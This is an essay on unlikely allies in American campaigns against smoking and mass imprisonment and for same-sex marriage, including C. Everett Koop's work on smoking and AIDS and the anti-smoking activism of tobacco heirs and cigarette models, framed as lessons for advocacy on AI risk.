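# Unlikely allies in the tobacco, criminal justice and marriage equality campaigns, and what they suggest for AI risk

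## What an unlikely ally is, and the three campaigns in outline

An unlikely ally is a person who speaks or acts for a cause despite being known to belong to a camp, such as a party, church or industry, that is expected to oppose it. Such allies took part in three American campaigns, against smoking, against mass imprisonment and for same-sex marriage. C. Everett Koop, the religious conservative who served as Ronald Reagan's surgeon general, campaigned against cigarettes. Ted Olson, a prominent Republican lawyer, joined the Democrat David Boies to challenge California's ban on same-sex marriage in court. People who want governments to act against AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI systems, have reason to ask what such allies achieved and how.

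The word "known" in the definition matters because if readers cannot tell that a petition's signatory is a Republican, her name counts like any other. The definition also excludes moderates, since nobody is surprised when they agree with part of what each side wants. An alliance can also become less surprising over time. In 1992 both presidential candidates competed to look toughest on crime. By the 2016 race, according to National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, Republicans attacked Hillary Clinton on everything except being soft on crime. A conservative who called for shorter sentences in 2016 was therefore a much less surprising ally than one who had done so in 1992.

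Unlikely allies often work inside a transpartisan coalition, whose members support the same policy for different ideological reasons. In a bipartisan compromise, by contrast, party leaders start from the centre and trade concessions. The political scientists Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, use prison reform as their main case of a transpartisan coalition. Liberals in that coalition blamed structural racism and crony capitalism for the size of the prison population, while conservatives blamed big government and stressed that offenders could find redemption. At an event described in New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* (2015), Dagan called the prison coalition a story of "true believers on each side reaching similar conclusions". Each group could want fewer prisoners without accepting the other's diagnosis.

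### Three kinds of ally

Some unlikely allies have never changed their minds, but are lifelong members of a camp who apply its values differently from most of their colleagues. Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, had long worried that federal criminal law reached too far, and he criticised mandatory minimum sentences early on. Richard Viguerie, who pioneered direct mail for the American right, was a Catholic who had long opposed the death penalty. Neither man had an old position to disown, so each could argue that conservative principles had favoured reform all along. A dissenter of this kind risks being heard out and then dismissed as an eccentric. Dagan and Teles recount that mainstream conservatives treated the libertarian critics of the drug war that way for years.

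The convert gives up an earlier view. In 1993 Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, urged conservatives to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue; he later backed prison reform. Newt Gingrich had championed tough punishment in Congress but joined the reformers by 2010. A convert knows from experience which arguments hold people to the old position. But people may suspect that someone has bought him or that he is following fashion. The conservative reformers whom Dagan and Teles studied typically answered this suspicion with a conversion story, a public account of how and why they changed position, often based on personal experience.

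An insider brings knowledge or symbolic standing, and sometimes both, from inside the opposing camp. A scientist who has worked for a cigarette company may know what its managers knew about nicotine, and other people can check that knowledge. The heir to a cigarette fortune may have no such knowledge, and has standing only because audiences find it hard to ignore a tobacco family's name on the other side of the argument.

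One person can fit more than one of these kinds. Pat Nolan, once the Republican leader in the California Assembly, had promoted prison construction before he served 25 months in federal prison on charges from an FBI sting. He was a convert, and his sentence also made him an insider of the prison system, which few legislators become.

### Four routes to influence

Unlikely allies are most familiar as persuaders of the public. Few voters study sentencing data or lung pathology themselves, so they rely on source cues, information about who holds a position, to form their own views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls people who supply an unexpected cue "surprising validators". In *Common Threat*, a Harvard Law Bulletin interview, he said that listeners pay closer attention when someone endorses a view they did not expect from that person. He added that people with deeply entrenched convictions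 will be sceptical whoever is speaking.

An unlikely ally can also make a position respectable within their own camp. This may mean persuading only a few hundred legislators, donors and activists, without changing general public opinion. Such people often hold back for fear that a new position will mark them as disloyal. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds?* (2016), a review of Dagan and Teles's book *Prison Break*, credits the Yale law professor Dan Kahan with the term "identity vouching" for the remedy, in which a trusted member of a group certifies that a new position is compatible with belonging to it. David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union, wanted to make reform views "in essence respectable" among conservatives and to restrain colleagues who were tempted to exploit law and order. Norquist said he was willing to listen when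 Keene raised an idea. The campaign Right on Crime, which began in Texas in 2010, offered the same assurance to Republicans across the country. The reviewer of *Prison Break* in Reason, a libertarian magazine, thought identity vouching also helped to explain support for gay marriage. This is plausible, though a remark in a book review is thin evidence for it.

Unlikely allies who hold public office can act as well as speak. A legislator's vote counts the same whether or not anyone expected it, and a governor's signature makes a bill law even if it persuades nobody. The unlikely ally adds a vote from the side where the campaign is short of votes. An unlikely ally's record may also protect him, as President Richard Nixon's anti-communism did when he opened relations with Beijing in 1972, hence the American political phrase "only Nixon could go to China". *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to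 China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models this idea. In the model, the politician in office knows more than voters do about the state of the world, and voters are also unsure of his ideology, so they cannot easily tell whether a policy reflects his knowledge or only his preferences. A hawk who proposes peace is unlikely to be following his own preferences, and under some conditions his electoral prospects improve the further the policy is from those he usually favours. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree once they had it, from issues that depend on values, where agreement is impossible. Politicians know which kind of issue they face and voters do not, so only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable.

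Finally, an insider can supply evidence. A company memo, a laboratory result or a first-hand account of a meeting can change a lawsuit or a regulation, even long after people have forgotten who disclosed it. The insider's reputation matters less here than on the other routes, because a court can test a document without liking the person who supplied it.

Success by one route is weak evidence of success by another. A prominent defection may get wide press coverage without changing any votes, and a private conversation between two friends in a state legislature may decide a bill that most voters never hear of. In *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom*, Dagan and Teles (2014) call conservatives' rethinking of prisons the most important force in the reversal, chiefly because it made reform respectable. Conservatives had driven the prison boom, so their change of mind let elected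 officials debate alternatives without fear of being dismissed as soft on crime.

### Why surprise can add credibility

An endorsement is informative only to the extent that the speaker would have withheld it if the claim were false. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 30% chance of being true (all the numbers here are illustrative). A predictable supporter of the cause endorses the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.80 if it is false, because he wants it to be true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, his endorsement raises the listener's belief to (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80), or about 34%. An opponent of the cause endorses the claim with probability 0.20 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, so her endorsement raises belief to (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02), or about 81%. Her endorsement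 has more effect because the ratio between her two probabilities is 10, while the supporter's is roughly 1.2. The opponent will probably keep quiet even if the claim is true, but her silence lowers belief only from 30% to about 26%. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied similar reasoning to foreign policy. Building on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert, she argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers in a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

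The result depends heavily on the 0.02 chance that the opponent would endorse a false claim. If listeners suspect her of wanting publicity or having taken money, and raise that chance to 0.10, her endorsement lifts belief to only about 46%. The effect therefore depends largely on her credibility with the particular audience. In *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?*, Glaeser and Sunstein likewise say that surprising validators promote agreement because the relevant audience already finds them credible. The example also assumes a claim that is true or false, so it fits "Smoking causes lung cancer" better than "Same-sex couples should be free to marry." Much of the marriage dispute was about values, and there an unexpected supporter may do more by vouching than by informing.

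There is some experimental evidence that surprising sources are persuasive. Four days before the 2024 presidential election, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, asked Americans how likely Donald Trump was to win, showed them an expert's forecast as quoted by either *The New York Times* or Fox News, and asked again. One study used a forecast that Trump would win and the other a forecast that he would lose. Surprise explained the size of the change in belief better than the credibility of the outlet did. But the largest changes came from Republicans who read in the *Times* that Trump would win and Democrats who read on Fox that he would lose, so the surprising source moved people most when its news was welcome. Reform campaigns usually face the harder task of persuading people of something unwelcome.

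### The three campaigns

Each campaign was a bounded reform, one for a specific change in law or behaviour that can be won in parts and revised later.

Cigarette manufacturers led the opposition to tobacco control. In 1954 they placed the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The ASCO Post's *The Surgeon General's Report on Tobacco Turns 50* describes the advertisement as a deliberate deception about the risks. The usual starting point for the campaign is the surgeon general's report of 1964, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Reformers wanted warnings, limits on advertising, smoke-free places and regulation of the product, and they got these piecemeal. Medical Xpress' *Glance* (2014) lists warning labels in 1965, the end of television and radio commercials in 1971 and a $206 billion settlement between cigarette makers and 46 states in 1998. Congress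 gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009. In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked. By 2025 only 9% did, according to preliminary federal data reported in Stobbe (2026), *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, although about 7% used electronic cigarettes. The campaign has not won a final victory, and the Trump administration's cuts have since eliminated the federal Office on Smoking and Health.

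Criminal justice reform had no single corporate enemy, but prosecutors and law-enforcement agencies resisted much of it. Republican orthodoxy was that "prison works", and Democrats feared looking weak. Reformers asked for shorter sentences, alternatives to prison for low-level offenders, humane conditions and help for people on release. Conservative involvement goes back at least to 1976, when the former Nixon aide Charles Colson founded the ministry Prison Fellowship, but the politics stayed hostile for decades while the prison population grew to 2.3 million. Texas passed its landmark reforms in 2007, the federal Second Chance Act followed in 2008, and the national prison population fell in each year from 2009 to 2012. Congress shortened some federal sentences through the First Step Act of 2018. This campaign has no end date either. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Criminal justice reform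 is alive. Thank conservatives* (2024) discussed federal supervision after release, which still covered about three of every four people leaving federal prison.

The marriage campaign's single demand was that states issue marriage licences to same-sex couples on the same terms as to anyone else. The Catholic bishops, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, most evangelical organisations and the Republican Party opposed it, as did many leading Democrats for years. Couples sued and lost in the early 1970s. The issue became national in 1993, when Hawaii's highest court cast doubt on the state's refusal to license same-sex marriages. In 1996 Congress responded with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and President Bill Clinton signed it. In 2004 Massachusetts became the first state to marry same-sex couples. Many other states added bans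 to their constitutions, including California, where voters approved Proposition 8 in 2008. In June 2015 the Supreme Court, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, required every state to license and recognise same-sex marriages.

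## Using a public office: C. Everett Koop on smoking and AIDS

C. Everett Koop came to Washington in 1981 as a renowned children's surgeon with almost no experience of public health. Anthony Fauci (2011), in *Presentation of the C. Everett Koop HIV/AIDS Health Leadership Award*, recalled that Koop was already a legend in academic medicine. Koop was also an evangelical Christian who had worked with the apologist Francis Schaeffer to attack abortion, infanticide and euthanasia. According to ThinkAdvisor's *C. Everett Koop, 1916-2013* (2013), conservatives cheered and liberals deplored Reagan's choice of him as surgeon general, the government's chief public voice on health, because of his religious convictions.

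Koop was 65 and the job had an age limit of 64, so Congress had to change the law before he could take it. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who opposed the nomination, had a say in the change because he chaired the House health subcommittee. The American Public Health Association (1981) wrote to Waxman that the post required more than a medical degree. In the Senate, Edward Kennedy led the questioning. Christianity Today's *Koop's Opposition Fades at Senate Committee Hearing* names only one other senator who pressed Koop hard, Howard Metzenbaum. Most of the opposition concerned abortion, UPI (1982) reported, although Koop had promised not to use the job as a "pulpit" for his views. The Senate confirmed him in November 1981 by 60 votes to 24 in UPI's count, or 68 to 24 in the roll-call database Voteview.

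Koop used the office to speak out on smoking and AIDS rather than abortion. When the administration pressed him for a report saying that abortion harmed women psychologically, he resisted because he saw no scientific evidence that it did. He continued to oppose abortion on moral grounds.

### Smoking

Koop was not an anti-smoking campaigner when he took office, and he had smoked an occasional pipe until the early 1970s. He came to the subject through the job, because Congress required an annual surgeon general's report on smoking and health. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Tobacco, Second-Hand Smoke, and the Campaign for a Smoke-Free America*, the tobacco industry's advertising and lobbying appalled him once he began to study smoking.

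In his first report, in 1982, Koop attributed 30% of cancer deaths to smoking. His next three covered heart disease, chronic lung disease, and the combined effect of smoking and workplace pollutants such as asbestos. In 1988 he reported that nicotine was addictive, which weakened the argument that smokers were freely choosing to smoke. The tobacco industry publicly contested all these findings.

A surgeon general has no regulatory authority, but the heavy press coverage of the 1982 report persuaded Koop that he could do a good deal through publicity and moral pressure. That year he testified to Congress in favour of rotating warning labels that named specific dangers, such as emphysema and harm to an unborn child. He kept advocating them after the White House withdrew its support under pressure from the tobacco industry. In 1986 he got a health warning onto packets of chewing tobacco and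 snuff. He failed to persuade the secretary of defense to stop selling discounted cigarettes to soldiers.

In May 1984, at a meeting of the American Lung Association in Miami, Koop called for a smoke-free society by 2000. The first children to have had anti-smoking lessons throughout their schooling would graduate that year. He asked smokers to quit voluntarily and everyone else to insist on their right to clean air. He had shown the speech to only a few advisers because he feared his superiors would oppose it.

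The second of those requests changed the argument. When campaigners spoke only of harm to smokers, a smoker could reply that the risk was his own business, a reply that appeals to anyone who distrusts governments that protect adults from themselves. That reply fails if his smoke also makes other people ill. A waitress needs her job and a child in the back of a car cannot get out, so neither has freely accepted the risk. A rule against smoking near them protects them and leaves the smoker free to smoke elsewhere. Koop's 1986 report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking*, supplied evidence for this position. It treated second-hand smoke as a measurable danger to bystanders, especially children, when many people had thought of it as an annoyance.

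The evidence also gave the two-thirds of Americans who didn't smoke in 1981 a health reason to object to smoke in offices and restaurants. Koop proudly called them a "militant army". The National Library of Medicine credits him with giving their movement the scientific basis and moral force that helped it win bans in federal buildings, on public transport and in many workplaces, but it offers no evidence that separates his contribution from that of researchers and local campaigners. It also credits his warnings with helping to reduce smoking from 33% of the population in 1981 to 26% in 1989, a fall that had many other causes.

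Koop was an unlikely ally on smoking mainly because of who had put him in office. Jesse Helms, the Republican senator from tobacco-growing North Carolina, had been one of his most notable supporters in the confirmation fight, but in 1988 Helms demanded an official investigation of him. Surgeons general had been warning Americans about cigarettes since 1964, so people would have expected the same from Koop whatever his politics. His conservatism therefore added little to his credibility on lung cancer. His own contribution was persistence and a willingness to annoy the administration that employed him.

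### The AIDS report

The Reagan administration at first kept Koop quiet about AIDS. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reported the first five cases in June 1981, while he was still waiting for confirmation. In 1983 his immediate superior, Edward Brandt, set up a task force on the disease and left Koop out of it. Brandt's office told reporters before press conferences that the surgeon general would not answer questions about AIDS, according to the National Library of Medicine's *AIDS, the Surgeon General, and the Politics of Public Health*. Koop joined the task force only in 1985. He wrote in a 2011 article, *The Early Days of AIDS, As I Remember Them*, that he had been excluded for five years, but in an earlier talk at the National Institutes of Health, with almost the same title, he had said three and a half. Both times he said he never understood why. The National Library of Medicine's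 *The AIDS Epidemic* points to Reagan's domestic policy staff, who feared that explicit debate about sex and drugs would alienate mainstream voters.

Reagan asked Koop for a report on AIDS in February 1986. The transcript held by the Reagan Library (1986) shows that he called for "a major report to the American people" on 5 February, in a speech at the Department of Health and Human Services. *The Surgeon General's Report on AIDS*, a staff summary from the drafting period, also gives February, and Koop remembered that no formal request ever followed the speech. Jennifer Brier's *Infectious Ideas* (2009) gives December 1985, possibly because the White House Domestic Policy Council had twice discussed a possible report with Koop before the speech, as he said in his talk at the National Institutes of Health. He had warned the council that some of Reagan's supporters would dislike the straight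 talk such a report would need.

Brier argues that senior officials thought Koop's beliefs made him the perfect author. They expected a religious conservative to recommend marriage, not condoms.

Koop began by meeting with 26 groups, among them the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, the Southern Baptists' Christian Life Commission, the American Medical Association and the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays. Some of the groups gave him evidence. The National Hemophilia Foundation, for example, told him of a study of 600 families of haemophiliacs, in which relatives had shared utensils, razors and in some cases toothbrushes with infected patients without catching the virus. Koop's staff also expected the meetings to create a "support mechanism" for distributing the report and getting people to accept it, and each group promised to help circulate it.

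Koop also took care to keep control of the writing. Otis Bowen, the new secretary of health and human services, let him write without the usual departmental clearance. Koop drafted the report at a stand-up desk in his basement and showed it to Fauci after the sixteenth draft. The Domestic Policy Council still had to approve it, and he expected its members to criticize it in detail. By his own account, he had a thousand copies printed on expensive glossy paper so that the cost of reprinting would discourage the council from asking for changes. He numbered the copies and told the members that he would collect them at the end of the meeting to prevent leaks. He then went through the text quickly, and they hardly discussed it.

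This story comes from Koop, whose memory was not always exact. In the same article he wrote that Reagan first mentioned AIDS in public in April 1987, though a few pages earlier he had described a February 1986 speech in which Reagan mentioned it. But papers that Brier found in the Reagan Library support Koop's broader claim of White House interference. In 1987 Gary Bauer, the president's chief domestic policy adviser, tried to stop Koop from reprinting the report unless he removed the discussion of condoms, which Koop refused to do.

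Koop released the report on 22 October 1986. It ran to 36 pages of plain language, and its most contentious advice concerned four subjects:

- **Sex education.** Koop wanted teaching about AIDS to start "at the lowest grade possible" and to cover homosexual as well as heterosexual relationships. Accounts of the report often give third grade as his recommendation. An official's note in the Reagan Library's *AIDS Education* file (1986) corrects this: at the press conference he had mentioned third grade as the age when children begin to ask relevant questions.
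- **Condoms.** In his statement to the press, which the journal Public Health Reports printed as *Surgeon General's Report on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome* (1987), Koop called condoms the best protection "barring abstinence" and advised using them with any partner who might be infected.
- **Testing.** He rejected compulsory blood tests as unnecessary, unworkable and too expensive. A recently infected person might not yet have antibodies, so a negative result could encourage him to take risks with other people. Koop favoured voluntary tests.
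- **Quarantine.** Since casual contact did not spread AIDS, he saw no role for general quarantine. He would let local authorities consider it only as a last resort, for an infected person who knowingly went on exposing others.

### Former allies and former opponents

Koop wrote in 2011 that liberals who had been his adversaries suddenly praised him while his conservative allies condemned him. Brier's documents support Koop's account. William Bennett, the secretary of education, sent Bauer one of Koop's speeches with passages marked as "straight homosexual propaganda". Carl Anderson, who worked in the White House Office of Public Liaison, ended a decades-long friendship with Koop. The conservative Washington Times attacked the report in an editorial, while The New York Times and The Washington Post praised it. Gil Gerald, who directed the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays, wrote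 to Koop that the report had "exceeded our expectations". Waxman, who had expected an ideologue, came to admire Koop.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Surgeon General's Report* (1986) held that Koop's statements carried "particular weight" because he had made anti-homosexual remarks before. Sunstein's idea of surprising validators, a phrase he used at least two decades later, rests on the same reasoning. But Koop had already become somewhat less surprising. A Los Angeles Times (1986) profile published a month before the report noted that even his detractors had begun to see that he had not taken his feelings about abortion from a right-wing primer.

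Koop denied having changed. In his memoirs, in a passage Brier quotes, he wrote that "scientific integrity and Christian compassion" had dictated his position on AIDS. He saw people with the disease, like newborns who needed surgery and unborn children, as weak people who needed an advocate. If this account is right, he was a lifelong dissenter within his camp, like Edwin Meese on criminal law, rather than a convert.

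His faith did affect the order in which he gave his advice. When he addressed the Southern Baptists' Christian Life Commission in March 1987, he recommended abstinence first, then faithful monogamy, and condoms for adults who had found neither acceptable or possible (Koop, 1987). He insisted that anyone who considered homosexual behaviour a sin must still love the sinner. He also suggested that better sex education might have spared many of the 400,000 teenage girls who had abortions each year. This was moral reframing, or arguing from the audience's values. But he would not leave out condoms, and he told audiences that a public health officer owed advice to all Americans, including those whose conduct he thought wrong.

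Koop's example did little to protect others who wanted to be equally frank. In October 1987 Helms held up safe-sex comic books from a gay men's health organisation on the Senate floor and proposed a ban on sexually explicit material in AIDS education. The Senate passed it 94 to 2.

### The mailing to every household

In the same year, Congress ordered the CDC to send a leaflet about AIDS to every household in the country by 30 June 1988. CDC staff planned and wrote the leaflet, although popular accounts often describe it as Koop's letter to the nation. Davis's *Understanding AIDS*, the agency's own evaluation, recounts that staff tested four possible signatories in focus groups: Koop, Bowen, the assistant secretary for health and Reagan. Koop and Reagan got the highest ratings, and participants thought Koop more credible on medical questions because he was a physician. The CDC brought him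 into the approval process only after these tests, and his changes to the text took four days of intensive work.

The focus groups therefore give little support to the theory that Koop's conservatism made him persuasive. Participants valued his profession, and a liberal doctor of equal fame might have done as well with them. Koop had more influence on the leaflet's language, since by Davis's account the writers used the explicit vocabulary he had pioneered in the 1986 report.

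About 107 million households received *Understanding AIDS* in May and June 1988. Special editions and bulk orders brought the print run to 126 million copies, at a cost of about $25.5 million. In three national surveys, at least 60% of those interviewed remembered receiving it, and about 80% of these had read at least part of it. Davis used such figures to estimate that it had almost 87 million adult readers. In a telephone poll by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, 85% thought the leaflet was a good use of government money and 2% were offended by it. Calls to the CDC's AIDS hotline rose 251% from their March and April levels. HIV antibody testing rose 38% from the same period a year earlier, though Davis cautions that an increase in testing sites may explain some of this.

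Changes in knowledge were smaller. Among the adults in the government's National Health Interview Survey, the answers moved as follows:

| Statement | Knew it, May–June 1988 | Knew it, August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| A virus causes AIDS | 58% | 64% |
| An infected person can look and feel healthy | 42% | 47% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the leaflet. The first survey period overlapped with delivery, so some respondents had probably read it already. Everyone was supposed to get a copy, so there was no comparison group. The leaflet was also one part of a national campaign that had begun in 1987 and included many broadcast announcements, according to Woods, Davis and Westover.

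Singer, Rogers and Glassman (1991) studied a longer period and judged the campaign's effect on public information to be "minimal". Their paper, *Public Opinion About AIDS Before and After the 1988 U.S. Government Public Information Campaign*, compared two national Gallup surveys of what people knew and wrongly believed about transmission, one carried out just before the campaign opened in October 1987 and the other several months after it ended. Knowledge had changed, but mostly along trends that began before the campaign and continued well after it.

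Both results can be true, because tens of millions of people may read a leaflet and learn little if newspapers and television have already told them most of it. Koop's report and speeches had generated part of that coverage since 1986, and a survey that starts in October 1987 cannot detect their effect. So the study is stronger evidence against the mailing and the campaign around it than against Koop's work as a whole. It also covers only knowledge, not attitudes. According to The Scientist's *Early AIDS Messages*, 47% of Americans in 1985 said they would rather avoid people with HIV. Davis has no comparable figures from before and after the mailing, and he acknowledges that the CDC never fully assessed whether the leaflet changed anyone's behaviour.

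Koop had forecast 270,000 AIDS cases by 1991, and the actual total was 206,000. The difference is weak evidence that his education campaign worked, although the National Library of Medicine takes it as a measure of the campaign's success. The forecast may have been too high, and because HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS, many of the people diagnosed by 1991 had caught the virus before Koop's report came out.

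### The office, the man and the years of delay

Much of what Koop did on smoking was part of the job. Any surgeon general in the 1980s would have had to publish the annual reports, and most would probably have reported that smoking caused cancer. The AIDS report depended far more on him. A more cautious official could have sent the draft through normal clearance and let the White House remove the references to condoms, or could have agreed to "update" the report when staff suggested it two weeks after publication.

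Yet Reagan probably would not have nominated a liberal with the same opinions on sex education. Koop's conservatism may thus have mattered less for its effect on the public than for its effect on the people who appointed him and then assigned him the report. They learned his views on condoms only after he had the authority to publish them.

Koop's personal standing sometimes gave him influence that his office did not. In his talk at the National Institutes of Health, he described a telephone call from a New Hampshire paediatrician, a former intern of his, who asked why he opposed compulsory AIDS tests for couples about to marry. Koop did not know that the caller was also a state legislator. The legislator went straight to the chamber, repeated what Koop had told him and moved to defeat the governor's testing bill, which failed.

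Koop also believed he had steered Reagan away from mandatory testing at a cabinet meeting in May 1987, where he caught the president's eye eight times and got to speak each time. His victory was less complete than he remembered, because at the end of that month Reagan gave a speech calling for wider screening. Time reported that some health officials welcomed it. Waxman attacked the plans and warned that testing without confidentiality was "destined to fail", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Koop said he had pleaded at least a dozen times for a meeting with Reagan about the epidemic. Their longest conversation took place in an anteroom during a presidential visit to the National Institutes of Health.

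The same office had kept Koop out of the debate on AIDS for most of his first term. By July 1985 the CDC had counted 11,737 cases and 5,812 deaths. Late that year Waxman, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Ignoring AIDS*, wrote in The Washington Post that it was surprising the president could stay silent while 6,000 Americans died. He suspected that Reagan's staff were protecting supporters who raised money by campaigning against homosexuals. By the time Koop's report appeared, the CDC had counted nearly 15,000 deaths.

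*Presidential silence, C. Everett Koop, and the surgeon general's report on AIDS* argues that Koop's report and the attention it drew made Reagan's silence look like a failure of leadership. Koop largely agreed about the president, but he also blamed the wider politics of homosexuality and the distance between gay patients and mainstream medicine. He suspected that people had died because of the delay, though nobody can say how many. Some of those who died before October 1986 had caught the virus before doctors knew it existed, and no report could have saved them. An earlier report would have had the best chance of saving people who were still uninfected in 1983 or 1984, when researchers were establishing how the virus spread and Brandt's office was telling reporters not to ask the surgeon general about AIDS.

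## Testifying from inside the trade: tobacco heirs and cigarette models

Tobacco campaigners also recruited heirs to cigarette fortunes and models who had posed in cigarette advertisements. These recruits held no office, and most knew no more about lung disease than any well-informed smoker. But reporters wanted to cover them, because an attack on cigarettes by a member of the Reynolds tobacco family was newsworthy in a way that a chest physician's was not. Cigarette advertisements work by linking the product with healthy, attractive people, and models could also counter that link directly by appearing in public after cancer surgery.

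Having profited from a product makes a witness more credible only if he or she risks losing something by speaking out. An heir who still owns shares speaks against his interest when he asks for a law that would lower their value, while one who sold his shares years ago risks his family's goodwill but little money. A model with cancer may want someone to blame, so a listener could discount what she says about the company while accepting that she is ill.

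### Patrick Reynolds

Patrick Reynolds was a grandson of R. J. Reynolds, founder of the company that made Camel and Winston cigarettes. His parents separated when he was three, and when he next saw his father, at nine, his father was lying down and gasping for breath with emphysema. His father died in 1964, when Patrick was 15. In 1989 Patrick told a convention of doctors that he had also lost his mother and two aunts, all smokers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Has Been Friend and Foe of Reynolds Grandson*. A half-brother, R. J. Reynolds III, died of emphysema and heart failure in 1994.

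Reynolds sold his tobacco stock in 1979, while still a smoker. He liked to say that he had a cigarette in one hand and the telephone to his broker in the other. He told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he was making large profits from a product he knew caused addiction and death. Accounts differ on how much stock he had and when he quit smoking. A Washington Post profile of July 1986, reprinted on Reynolds's website in *Newsclips 1986*, mentions a "modest portfolio" of company shares, but the Los Angeles Times' *Fighting the Giant* (1994) puts the value at $2.5 million. The earlier reports say he quit in 1984, and the later one says 1986. These discrepancies don't affect his argument, but opponents can use them against him because his main asset as a witness is his life story.

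On 18 July 1986 Reynolds testified to a House subcommittee in favour of a bill that would have banned all cigarette advertising and promotion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Prohibit All Cigarette Ads*, he called such advertising "the single biggest lie perpetrated on the American people". Victoria Brynner showed the subcommittee a recording in which her father, the actor Yul Brynner, blamed smoking for the lung cancer that killed him. Koop, who unlike Reynolds answered to the White House, also supported the bill but was absent, reportedly because the White House chief of staff had blocked his testimony that day.

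The tobacco and advertising industries argued that a ban would violate free speech and would hardly reduce smoking. An heir's change of heart was irrelevant to both claims. Congress took no final action that year and has never passed a complete ban.

Industry representatives also questioned Reynolds's motives, pointing out that his campaign coincided with the release of *Eliminators*, a horror film in which he played a half-man, half-machine creature. Reynolds was sensitive to the charge and wanted to cut his acting career from the biography the American Lung Association gave to reporters. Two of the association's officials talked him out of it, arguing that children who had enjoyed the film would look up to him. By 1994 he was earning his living from lectures, at an average fee of $3,000, though he said he had spent about half his inheritance on the cause.

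He campaigned for several other measures, with mixed results:

- **Cigarette taxes.** In 1988 he gave his last two company shares to the campaign for Proposition 99, the ballot measure that raised California's cigarette tax. A half-brother had given him the shares on condition that he not sell them.
- **Smoking on aircraft.** Reynolds told the House aviation subcommittee that cabins recirculated toxic smoke and that smoking on board was a fire risk. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1987 and on nearly all domestic flights two years later, after a long campaign by flight attendants and nonsmokers' groups.
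- **Company policy.** At the 1993 annual meeting of RJR Nabisco, the company's successor, he asked the directors to lobby for an advertising ban. He argued that a ban on every manufacturer would put none at a disadvantage. Associated Press reports in *Newsclips 1991* record that the company promised to improve cigarette sales instead, and that Reynolds and four other anti-smoking shareholders failed to win seats on the board.

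Reynolds got publicity for all these causes, but none of the evidence shows that a measure passed because of him. He also could not disclose how the company worked, because by 1992 no member of the family had held a significant post there for 50 years.

### The people in the advertisements

Janet Sackman modeled for Lucky Strike in the late 1940s. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Janet Sackman* dates the work to 1947, but she gave the year as 1949 in her own account, recorded in Crevits's *I Lost My Voice* (1998). She was 17 and did not smoke. A tobacco executive suggested that she learn, so that she would know how to hold a cigarette. In 1983 surgeons removed her larynx because of cancer, and her damaged voice later stunned audiences.

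In 1992 Sackman led a protest against the Virginia Slims women's tennis tournament in New York. The brand was already withdrawing from the sport. The number of tournaments it sponsored had recently fallen from 18 to six, according to *Janet Sackman Leads Virginia Slims Protest* (1992). That October she toured Europe to argue for a ban on cigarette advertising in the European Community. Connolly (1992), in *Wayne McLaren*, called the tour a "smashing success", but he was a campaigner and gave no measure of its effect. European governments did not agree on a ban until 1998, and the European Court of Justice annulled it two years later.

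Two men who had advertised Winston, a Reynolds brand, also turned against the trade. Alan Landers posed for it in the 1960s and developed lung cancer at 47. *Role Models* (2021), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that he was a sought-after speaker in the 1990s and expressed shame at having promoted a lethal product. David Goerlitz was the "Winston Man" for much of the 1980s. He publicly gave up smoking and testified to Congress against cigarette advertising in 1989. Goerlitz said that when he asked company executives why they didn't smoke, they replied that they left it to "the poor, the blacks, and the stupid". Connolly repeats this on Goerlitz's word alone, but if accurate, it is damning evidence of how the industry saw its customers. Goerlitz broke with the anti-smoking movement too in 2007, and later promoted vaping.

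David McLean, who played the Marlboro Man on television in the 1960s, had his main influence after he died of cancer in 1995. The next year, his widow and son sued Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro. They alleged that he had to smoke up to five packs per take to get the right look, and that the company had sent him cartons as gifts. *Lawsuit by Family of Marlboro Man Clears Legal Hurdle*, published by the family's lawyers, Howarth & Smith, reports that a federal judge declined to dismiss the case and sent it to an appeals court for review. The fact-checking site Snopes says the case was still pending in 1999 and cautions that nobody can prove that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. McLean's role made the suit memorable, but his family still had to prove what the company had done.

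Wayne McLaren, a rodeo rider and stuntman, learned at 49 that he had lung cancer. In the last months of his life he spoke to schoolchildren in Boston and to a committee of the Massachusetts legislature, which was considering a cigarette tax to pay for health education. Voters approved such a tax in November 1992, about three months after he died.

In April 1992 McLaren went to the Philip Morris annual meeting in Richmond, Virginia, with Gregory Connolly, who ran the Massachusetts anti-smoking office. Wearing a white cowboy hat, he seconded Connolly's proposal that the company study the effect of its advertising on young people. *Cowboys, cancer, kids, and cash flow* (Blum, 1992) reported that the proposal won 6.58% of the votes, enough to make a second vote likely in 1993. McLaren probably changed few of those votes, since large shareholders usually vote by proxy before a meeting. He had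 more effect on the local television crews, who crowded round him outside.

### Was McLaren the Marlboro Man?

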